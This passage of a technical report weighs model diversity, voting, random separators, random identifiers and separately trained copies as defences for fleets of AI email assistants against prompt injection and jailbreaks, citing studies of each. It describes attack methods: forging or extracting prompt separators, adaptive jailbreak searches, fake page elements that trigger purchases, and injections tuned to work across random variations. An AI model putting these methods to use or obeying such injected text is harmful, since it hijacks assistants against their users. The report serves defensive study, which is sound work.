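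Adding more versions makes up for some of this. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, five programs would reach a failure rate of one in a billion if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen when the same inputs are difficult for all of them. Extra versions can also do harm. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a majority of three will get it wrong 65% of the time, and larger majorities will do worse. Requiring every version to approve an action avoids this problem, since one correct refusal is enough to block it, but it also blocks acceptable actions whenever one version refuses by mistake.

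### An attacker who chooses the input

Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random, which suits radar readings. An attacker who has practised will send only inputs that work.

In the example with 2% hard inputs, an attacker trying random inputs would need 69 attempts for an even chance of defeating one program and 139 for an even chance of defeating two at once. Adding the second program therefore only doubles the attacker's work. If the programs failed independently, it would increase the work about a hundredfold, to about 6,900 attempts.

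Practice can also reveal what the hard inputs have in common. An attacker who knows this can ignore the other 98% and try only hard inputs, about a quarter of which defeat both programs. Three attempts then give a better than even chance of defeating both. An input that succeeds will keep working until somebody repairs one of the programs. The 0.5% figure is the rate of accidental failures and is almost no help in predicting how often a prepared attack will succeed.

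Two checks protect better when they tend to fail on different inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) extends the formula to two unlike checks, such as a model that writes code and another that reviews it. Their joint failure rate is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of their difficulty, which measures how much they tend to fail on the same inputs. If each tends to succeed on the inputs where the other fails, the covariance is negative, and they fail together less often than two independent checks with the same average failure rates.

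Ghanem regards buying from a second vendor as weak evidence of this. He proposes testing it directly by comparing how often a reviewer misses flaws from the builder it checks with how often it misses flaws from elsewhere. A company could test its assistants the same way, by collecting injections that hijacked its main model and checking whether they hijack the second model more often than other injections do.

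Checks that share a component may not be independent at all. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, a September 2026 case study, describes two checks on a satellite catalogue that imported the same constants. No input could have made them disagree about a satellite's status code, so comparing their results could never expose a mistake in those constants. Two models that judge an email from the same model-written summary would have a similar problem.

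### Voting among models that make mistakes

Language models make it easy to produce many versions of a program, and researchers have repeated the old experiments with them. These studies concern ordinary errors, with no attacker choosing the inputs.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's original task to agents built on 23 models, in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. When these 48 programs were run on a million random inputs, 27 never failed. However, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Using a different company's agent often made no difference. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs had failures, and 87 of these pairs failed on exactly the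 same inputs. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

Majority voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three voting together failed 131 times. But one program failed 10,469 times, which is more than half of all the single-program failures. Without it, the average would have been about 173, so a team could have got most of the improvement by testing the programs and throwing out the worst.

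The broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), covered twelve models, 224 programming problems and five languages. Voting among five programs raised average reliability, the share of cases in which the result passed every test, from 0.88 to 0.91. That was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain, so using different models made a real difference. Varying the prompt style barely mattered.

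No combination of models was more reliable than the best model alone. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b had a reliability of 0.98 by itself, while the best pair reached 0.97. In an average group, voting mostly protected against having picked a poor model.

The choice of models to mix also mattered. Mixed groups drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, achieved 69% of the possible gain with five programs, while one pair of weak models did worse with voting than without it. In this study, stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but Kim and colleagues had found that accurate models agreed more often in their mistakes on benchmark questions. A buyer therefore can't infer from a model's quality how much variety it will add.

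Nogueira and colleagues also looked for the causes of the failures by hand. For one problem, 34 partly correct programs had 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most of the programs had the same fault. Random tests can therefore make versions look more varied than they are. An attacker who understood the shared fault could look for an input that exposed it in every program that had it.

### Seven layers against an attacker

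The best evidence on attacks comes from jailbreaks. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (August 2026), Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and attacked them with an automated search that used information about which safeguards were in place. The layers included a separate guard model that screened requests and replies, filters for strange-looking text, and programs that examined the model's internal activity. An attack had to get past every layer to succeed.

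With no safeguard, the search got harmful answers to 74% of requests. The guard model alone cut this to 3%. Most of the other layers had almost no effect by themselves, and the best of them left the rate at 65%.

Because the guard model provided nearly all the protection, Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the other six layers without it. From the requests that had got past each of the six separately, they would have predicted a success rate of 47% for attacks on the combination. When the search attacked all six together, it succeeded 57% of the time. The combination still protected better than the best single layer, but by less than half the predicted margin. They also attacked four pairs of layers, and no pair did better than its stronger layer alone.

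The separate tests were too optimistic because an attacker who adapts uses a different text against each layer. If one text gets a request past the first layer and another gets the same request past the second, each might still fail against the other layer, which would make the pair safer than the separate results suggest. But a further search might find a single text that gets past both, even for a request where an earlier search had failed against one of the layers. The separate tests can't show which will happen, so testers need to attack the combined system directly.

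The results changed again when a language model rewrote the requests. With about a thirtieth of the search budget, it got 19% of them past the guard model instead of 3%. One filter's results depended even more on the type of attack. It blocked every request that ended in a known string of odd characters, but none of the 100 that the search had written in fluent sentences. A company that had tested only one of these attacks would have badly misjudged the filter.

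All seven layers together let through 2% of attacks, which is statistically no different from the guard model's 3%. But they also refused 83% of harmless requests, up from 26% with the guard model alone and 8% with no safeguard. Some layers changed what the model wrote, and of the 100 harmless requests, the combination refused 23 that no layer had refused on its own. The harmless requests were designed to resemble harmful ones, so the refusal rate should be lower for ordinary office mail.

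These are old models and the attacker wrote the whole request, so the percentages don't carry over to email assistants. At the Arena's transfer rates, requiring a second model's agreement would have stopped between 19% and 56% of the attacks that broke Opus 4.5. That is useful but far from a hundredfold reduction, and those attackers weren't trying to fool two models at once. If the company started with the weaker model and added Opus as a check, it would stop nearly all the attacks that had broken only the weaker model, but it could stop them just as well by running the assistant on Opus.

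### A program that limits what the agent may do

A fixed program can check an agent's actions without interpreting the email. For example, it might allow payments only to companies on a list of the user's known billers, a design analysed in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026). The wording of an email can't influence such a program, because the program checks only the payee's name. Ghanem regards such checks as truly independent of the models for the faults they cover. However, they cover only the faults that somebody anticipated when writing them.

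How well these programs are written matters a great deal. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared four of them in a test environment with 12 tools, including email, file storage and machine settings. It tested each program on 33 variants of harmful actions, such as an email with an extra recipient slipped into the address line.

| What the program checks | Harmful variants it allowed, out of 33 |
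|---|---|
| Whether the tool is on an approved list | 27 |
| The details of the action, with simple rules | 18 |
| The details of the action, with stricter rules | 6 |
| Whether the user's task calls for this exact action, and where confidential data may go | 1 |

Aljumaily and colleagues then ran attacks on agents built on two small open models. The models attempted the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of cases, and the strictest program let through only 1.3% and 7.7%. A check can therefore protect an assistant whose model is very easy to fool. The attacks that remained possible used actions the user had permitted, for instance by putting false statements in a report or a phishing link in an email to an approved recipient. Stricter rules about recipients and files can't stop these attacks, which could do serious damage if people act on what they read.

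That experiment used attacks fixed in advance. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) had warned about this problem in June in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They pointed out that developers had tested these designs on fixed sets of attacks, the same method that had made earlier defences look strong until Nasr and colleagues attacked them adaptively. The warning is slightly overstated, as they partly acknowledge, because the developers of one design, Progent, had tried some adaptive attacks.

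Progent checks each tool request against a list of rules. Narisetty and colleagues tested it with a small open model and found that it cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. A language model writes the rules and can loosen them as the agent works, so the researchers also wrote an attack that targeted this weakness. It presented the harmful action as a routine step that the user had already approved, and it succeeded only 2.6% of the time, less often than the ordinary attack.

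This is mildly encouraging, but the disguise may simply have made the agent less likely to obey. The researchers tried only one adaptive template, and they work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools of this type. The protection also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack, from 45% without Progent to 27% with it. The evidence was still incomplete in November, since Aljumaily and colleagues tested adaptive attackers only in a simulation based on assumed success rates.

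Fixed programs can also fail in every inbox at once. If all 1,000 assistants use the program with simple rules, they all have the same 18 holes. But a person can read the rules, and closing a hole in them is usually much easier than retraining a model. The company also has to make sure the agent can't change the rules. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* describes a case in which an injection made an agent change a setting and then run a command that the check would otherwise have denied.

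### When a second model is worth its cost

For most companies, setting a fixed limit on what assistants may do or moving the whole fleet to a more robust model is a better first step than adding a second model. Mixing makes sense after that if the company has tested actual injections on both models and found that few work on both, if the models are about equally hard to break, and if losing many assistants at once would be much worse than losing the same number over several months.

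Two models may still be too few. Suppose again that the company's technicians can restore 50 assistants a day, and that each campaign has a 2% chance of working on each model. With one model, a successful attack hijacks about 500 assistants, 450 more than the technicians can restore in a day. With two models, it hijacks about 250, which is 200 too many, but attacks succeed twice as often. The average excess per campaign therefore falls only from 9 assistants to 8. To keep a typical successful attack within the limit of 50, the company would need to test and maintain ten models, and an attack that works on one must not work on the others.

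A redundant check makes the most sense for actions that are rare and hard to undo. An assistant may send 50 emails a day but pay only one invoice a week, so having a second model check each payment adds little work, and a mistaken refusal only means a person has to look at the invoice. The company should limit how often the assistant can resubmit a refused payment, because if the checker wrongly approves one harmful request in ten, independently each time, a hijacked assistant has about an even chance of getting the payment through within seven tries.

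## Whether randomising each copy restores protection

A company can make its assistants differ without a second developer by keeping one model for all 1,000 and giving each copy, or each request, a random variation that the attacker doesn't know. This is the artificial diversity that Birman and Schneider recommended to the Air Force for its uniform desktop computers. Programmers have used it for decades, and it usually costs much less than running two models.

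### Moving a program's memory around

A program keeps its data and instructions at numbered addresses in memory. In a buffer overflow attack, the attacker sends the program more data than it has set aside room for. The excess spills into neighbouring memory and replaces the address of the instruction the program will run next with the address of code the attacker wants to run. If every computer keeps that code at the same address, the same message works on all of them.

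Address-space randomisation moves the code to a random address when the program starts. A message prepared for a different address then usually crashes the program instead of taking it over.

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, tested this protection on a web server running 32-bit Linux. The address they needed had 16 random bits, so their attack tried up to 65,536 values one by one. A wrong guess crashed the process handling the connection, but the server replaced it with another that had the same memory layout. The right guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds, which revealed the address. The search needs 32,768 guesses on average, and in ten trials it took an average of 216 seconds.

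Choosing a new address after each guess would only have roughly doubled the attacker's work, as one extra random bit would. If there are N possible addresses and the right one stays fixed, the attacker can rule out each failed guess and needs (N + 1)/2 guesses on average. If the address changes after every guess, the average is N. Adding many bits helps much more. A 64-bit computer can probably randomise at least 40 bits of the address, and at the speed of the 2004 attack, guessing 40 bits would take about 115 years on average.

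Shacham and colleagues also got around part of the randomness. Earlier attacks of this type needed a second address, which had 24 random bits of its own. Their attack used a pointer that the program had already left in memory, so it didn't need the second address.

### What a secret has to do

A random variation protects a copy only if it meets three conditions:

1. The attack depends on the secret.
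2. The attacker can't easily guess the secret or extract it.
3. A failed guess costs the attacker something.

The web server's 24 extra bits of randomness didn't help because the attack didn't depend on them. The other 16 were too few, and a wrong guess delayed the attacker by only a fraction of a second.

Stopping an attacker from guessing repeatedly is difficult. If the server shut down after every crash, anyone could take it offline by guessing wrongly on purpose. If it shut down only after ten crashes in a minute, the attacker could still make nine guesses a minute. Blocking the sender doesn't stop someone who controls thousands of hijacked computers and uses each one once.

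A secret that meets all three conditions makes practising much less useful, because the attacker's imitation inbox has a different secret from the real ones. The attacker has to guess on real assistants, where failures may attract attention. But a large fleet gives the attacker more chances, since one guess emailed to 1,000 assistants with separate secrets is tested against all 1,000. If there are only 84 possible secrets, the guess will be right for about 12 assistants, while if there are 65,536, there is about a 1.5% chance that it is right for at least one. A company with 1,000 assistants therefore needs about ten more random bits in each secret than a company with one assistant to be equally safe from a lucky guess.

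We can also ask how well an attacker can do without the secret. Let f(x, s) be the probability that text *x* hijacks a copy whose secret is *s*. If every copy has its own random secret, the best text that an attacker can prepare in advance will hijack an average share of

max E[f(x, s)]

of the copies, where E averages over the secrets and max picks the best text. For N memory addresses this share is 1/N, because each message fits only one address. But a model may follow the same sentence in an email whatever the secret is. The share is then as high as it would be without randomisation.

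### Random separators

Prompts often use separators to mark where untrusted text begins and ends. An attacker who knows the closing separator can write it inside an email, so that the rest of the email seems to come from the company. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) proposed Polymorphic Prompt Assembling to prevent this. For each request, a program picks one of 84 pairs of separators at random, puts the untrusted text between them and adds an instruction to ignore any commands in that text.

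Wang and colleagues ran 1,200 attack texts five times each against four models. Attacks succeeded most often against Llama 3.3 70B (8.17%), followed by DeepSeek-V3 (4.28%), GPT-4 (1.92%) and GPT-3.5 (1.83%). These rates are low, but the paper gives none for the same attacks without the separators, so some of the resistance may come from the models themselves. The agents' only task was to summarise text, and Wang and colleagues left adaptive attackers to future work.

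If the attacker knows the list of *n* separators and guesses one at random, the attack succeeds with probability

1/n + (1 − 1/n) · p,

where *p* is the chance that it works despite a wrong guess. Wang and colleagues refined their separators until *p* averaged 5% or less. At 5%, the total for 84 separators is about 6.1%, of which right guesses contribute only 1.2 percentage points. Even an unlimited supply of separators would leave 5%.

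The appearance of the separators also mattered. Long separators with labels such as "BEGIN" worked best, and emoji separators never brought attack success below 10%. If the attacker doesn't know the separator, its appearance can matter only through its effect on the model. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from making the boundary clear to the model, which a fixed separator could also do.

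In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (May 2026), Dorzhiev and Liu replaced the pool with a new separator for every request. This raised the randomness from about 6 bits to 96 and added at most a few milliseconds per request.

| Attack | Model | Success with the pool of 84 | Success with a fresh separator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised spelling and urgency | Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 38% |
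| Disguised spelling and urgency | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 38% |
| Manipulated context | Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 0% |
| Instruction split into pieces | Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 13% |
| Several techniques combined | Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | 20% |

The percentages for split instructions and combined techniques come from 30 runs each, and the others from 100. The difference on DeepSeek is small enough to be due to chance.

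The attack with disguised spelling still worked 38% of the time against a separator that nobody could have guessed, so it didn't depend mainly on knowing the separator. Greater secrecy can't explain the improvement on Llama, because the attacks in the table were fixed texts that didn't try to guess the separator, and a guess would have matched the old pool only 1.2% of the time. The improvement more likely came from the form of the new separators, which are all long and labelled, like those that had worked best in 2025. To check this, Dorzhiev and Liu could use one separator of the new form for every request. If the disguised-spelling attack still succeeded 38% of the time, randomness would have contributed nothing against it.

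A request to repeat the separator also exposed it in every run, whether it came from the pool or was freshly generated. This is consistent with Deep and colleagues' finding that persistent attackers could extract secrets from the standing instructions of three current models. A fresh separator limits the damage because the next request has a different one. The attacker also has to receive the leaked separator, which is harder by email than in a chat.

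Developers can instead train a model to respect separators that everyone knows. *LTBD* (2026) tested such a defence against an attacker who knew all four of its separators and forged them in five arrangements. The forgeries had almost no advantage over a plain injection. The protection came from the model's learned numerical representations of the real separators, so typing similar characters didn't reproduce their effect. However, the model had seen the same five arrangements in training, so a new kind of forgery might do better.

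Other defences mark the untrusted text throughout. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest to attack an email assistant, one defence replaced the spaces in each email with a short random string and used separators with random endings. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that no reversible marking is safe for every possible model, because for any marking, some model would react to the marked text exactly as another model reacts to the plain text. Real models may behave better than this worst case, but the marking can't guarantee it. In the competition held by Nasr and colleagues, people found 265 successful attacks on a marking defence that had looked strong against fixed attacks.

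### Attacks that need the right identifier

Random secrets are more effective when the attacker has to refer to something exactly. An agent that browses the web receives a list of the buttons and text on each page, each with an identifier. If the identifiers are sequential numbers, an attacker can predict the purchase button's number. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, hid a false list entry in a product review. The entry looked like a "read more" button but had the purchase button's number, so an agent trying only to read the reviews would click to buy. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser, but failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which uses random identifiers.

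Choi and colleagues then tested six models with and without random six-character identifiers. Attacks on web pages succeeded between 33% and 100% of the time without identifiers, depending on the model. Adding identifiers stopped every attack in which the attacker guessed wrongly or didn't guess. When the attacker had the right identifier, the success rate returned to between 60% and 100%, so this attack depended on knowing it. Six random letters and digits allow about 2.2 billion combinations, so a guess would almost certainly fail even against 1,000 assistants at once.

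The method worked less well on a broader set of office tasks. Here the researchers added random endings to the names of the fields in the agent's data, such as the sender of an email. Successful attacks on GPT-5.2 fell from 53 of 108 to 31, with little loss of performance on ordinary work. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra payment in an account history it was adding up. The agent counted the payment even though its field names had the wrong endings. Random names are therefore a useful, low-overhead protection for buttons, files and accounts, but they don't stop an attacker who only needs the agent to accept false information.

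### Rewording, voting and sampling

A company could also word the standing instructions differently for each copy. Wang and colleagues tried five wordings on GPT-3.5 with the same separators, and attack success ranged from 21% to 95%. Choosing among the five at random would have averaged about 47%, more than twice the rate for the best wording. Random rewording makes sense only if all the wordings are about equally strong, and even then it helps only against injections that rely on particular phrases in the instructions.

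SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, makes several versions of a request, changes some characters at random in each, runs the model on every version and follows the majority. This can work very well against the strings of odd characters that automated searches produce. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), changing a small percentage of the characters often cuts the success rate of such strings more than tenfold.

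*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) explains that SmoothLLM's original guarantee assumes an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. Attacks written in ordinary language don't meet this assumption, because a model can usually understand an instruction with a few typing errors. The survey *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025) reports that SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of such an attack 29-fold on GPT-3.5, but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4.

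Voting makes an attack that usually fails on a single version even less likely to succeed, and one that usually works even more likely to. Suppose an assistant reads eleven randomly altered versions of an email and takes a majority vote, and each version has the same independent chance of hijacking it. The attack wins the vote about 8% of the time if that chance is 30%, and about 92% of the time if it is 70%. The assistant also needs eleven times as much computing, and a random change could corrupt an account number in a genuine email.

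The random sampling that models already use offers no lasting protection if the attacker can keep trying. An assistant with a 30% chance of following an injection each time has only about a 3% chance of resisting all of ten identical emails. If each assistant instead made its random choices once and repeated them whenever it read the same email, about 700 of 1,000 would resist the first email and every later copy. Each assistant would need its own random choices, because otherwise identical assistants would all fail or all resist.

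In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that randomising the defences of image classifiers, programs that identify what is in a picture, helps attackers who keep trying. They call this the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. They also removed the randomness from three such defences, and most of the protection remained because it came from how the defences processed the image. Two were about as robust as before. The third got 67% of attacked images right with one fixed pattern of noise and 88% with random noise, but alternating between two patterns raised this to 83%.

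Choosing a new memory address for each guess helps slightly because an attacker who tries a different guess each time can rule out the wrong ones if the secret stays fixed. An attacker who repeats one message, however, gets a new chance whenever the randomness changes. A company should therefore keep refreshing a secret that the attacker has to name exactly, such as a button's identifier. It has less reason to refresh a variation that only affects how likely an injection is to work.

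### Text that works on average

An attacker who can't learn the secret can look for a text that works with most secrets. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced this idea for image classifiers. A small change to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, but the effect often disappears when the camera angle changes. The paper's method applies many random transformations during the search and chooses the change that works best on average.

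Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used the method against a defence that randomly resized each picture and placed it at a random position in a larger frame. The defence had about 12,500 combinations of size and position to choose from. Its inventors had found that the classifier kept 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, and they thought an attack covering many more combinations was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used averaging to bring the accuracy down to 0% without knowing which combination the defence would choose, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

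Attackers of image classifiers could calculate how each pixel affected the result, which someone attacking a rented language model usually can't do. But the attacker can still average over the random differences between copies by trial and error. They can set up imitation assistants with many different separators or instructions, try each draft of the attack on all of them, and keep improving the one that succeeds most often. They need to know roughly how the separators or instructions vary, but not which ones the target uses.

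In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a similar search on current agents. The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, so the search scores each injection by how many different user requests it works with. The search runs for only six rounds, and in each round a language model uses the scores to write a new version. On GPT-4o-mini with no added defence, the resulting injections succeeded 52.4% of the time, compared with 23.1% for the best earlier automated method with the same number of trials. They also succeeded 28.0% of the time against a filter that had stopped every fixed attack. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more resistant model, the rate against that filter was only 4.6%.

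User requests vary naturally, and this probably changes an assistant's behaviour more than a new separator does. A single attack text could still work across many requests. However, Ma and colleagues didn't randomise the prompts, and neither Wang and colleagues nor Dorzhiev and Liu tested an attacker who searched for a text that worked on average. The success rates for random separators therefore probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

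### Could copies differ as much as people do?

People differ in what they know and how suspicious they are. An accountant who knows that a supplier hasn't changed banks will reject a forged invoice however well it's worded. Giving each copy of the assistant a random separator is like printing each employee's copy of the invoice in a different font. It changes how the text is presented but gives the assistant no such knowledge.

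Assistants could get some of this variety if each kept notes on its own user's suppliers and colleagues and on past attempts at fraud. Jain and colleagues found that a defending model lost fewer contests when it had a record of earlier attacks, although their experiments were small. Such notes are useful even if the attacker knows about them, because they help the assistant judge whether a message is true. But an attacker who can add false notes could use them against the user.

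A more ambitious approach is to train the copies separately, for instance by fine-tuning each on different examples. An attacker couldn't rent or download these private versions, so it would be hard to find out how they differ. It is unclear whether the differences would stop an injection that works on one copy from working on the others.

Evidence from older systems is mildly encouraging. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) found that adding randomness to both the training and the use of programs that detect spam and network intrusions made them more robust. But those programs only sort their input into categories. In the digit-recognition experiment by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, different starting weights alone gave less protection than deeper differences. Fine-tuned copies of a language model may be even more alike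 than these older systems, because they all start from the same trained weights and have already learned to follow instructions.

If injections transfer easily between the copies, training each copy separately gives little protection. Suppose there are ten equally common versions and the attacker practises on one. If the attack is 80% as successful on the other nine, it still compromises 82% as many assistants as it would if all the copies were identical. If it is only 20% as successful on them, it compromises 28% as many. There seems to be no published measurement of how well injections transfer between separately fine-tuned copies of one language model.

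Training the versions could be fairly cheap with a method such as LoRA, but testing them would cost more. A model as robust as Claude Fable 5.1 would need about 3,000 attempts, so testing 1,000 versions that robust would take about 3 million. Some versions would probably be weaker than others, and every repair would need checking on all of them. Training each copy from scratch might produce deeper differences, but each copy would then cost as much as a new language model, and the copies would still learn from much of the same text.

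A first experiment could fine-tune ten copies of an open model on different material, find injections that hijack one copy, and compare how often they work again on that copy and on the other nine. The experiment should also let the attacker make private versions of the same base model and search for injections that work on all of them, since a real attacker could do the same. An injection that worked on twenty private versions might well work on the company's copies.
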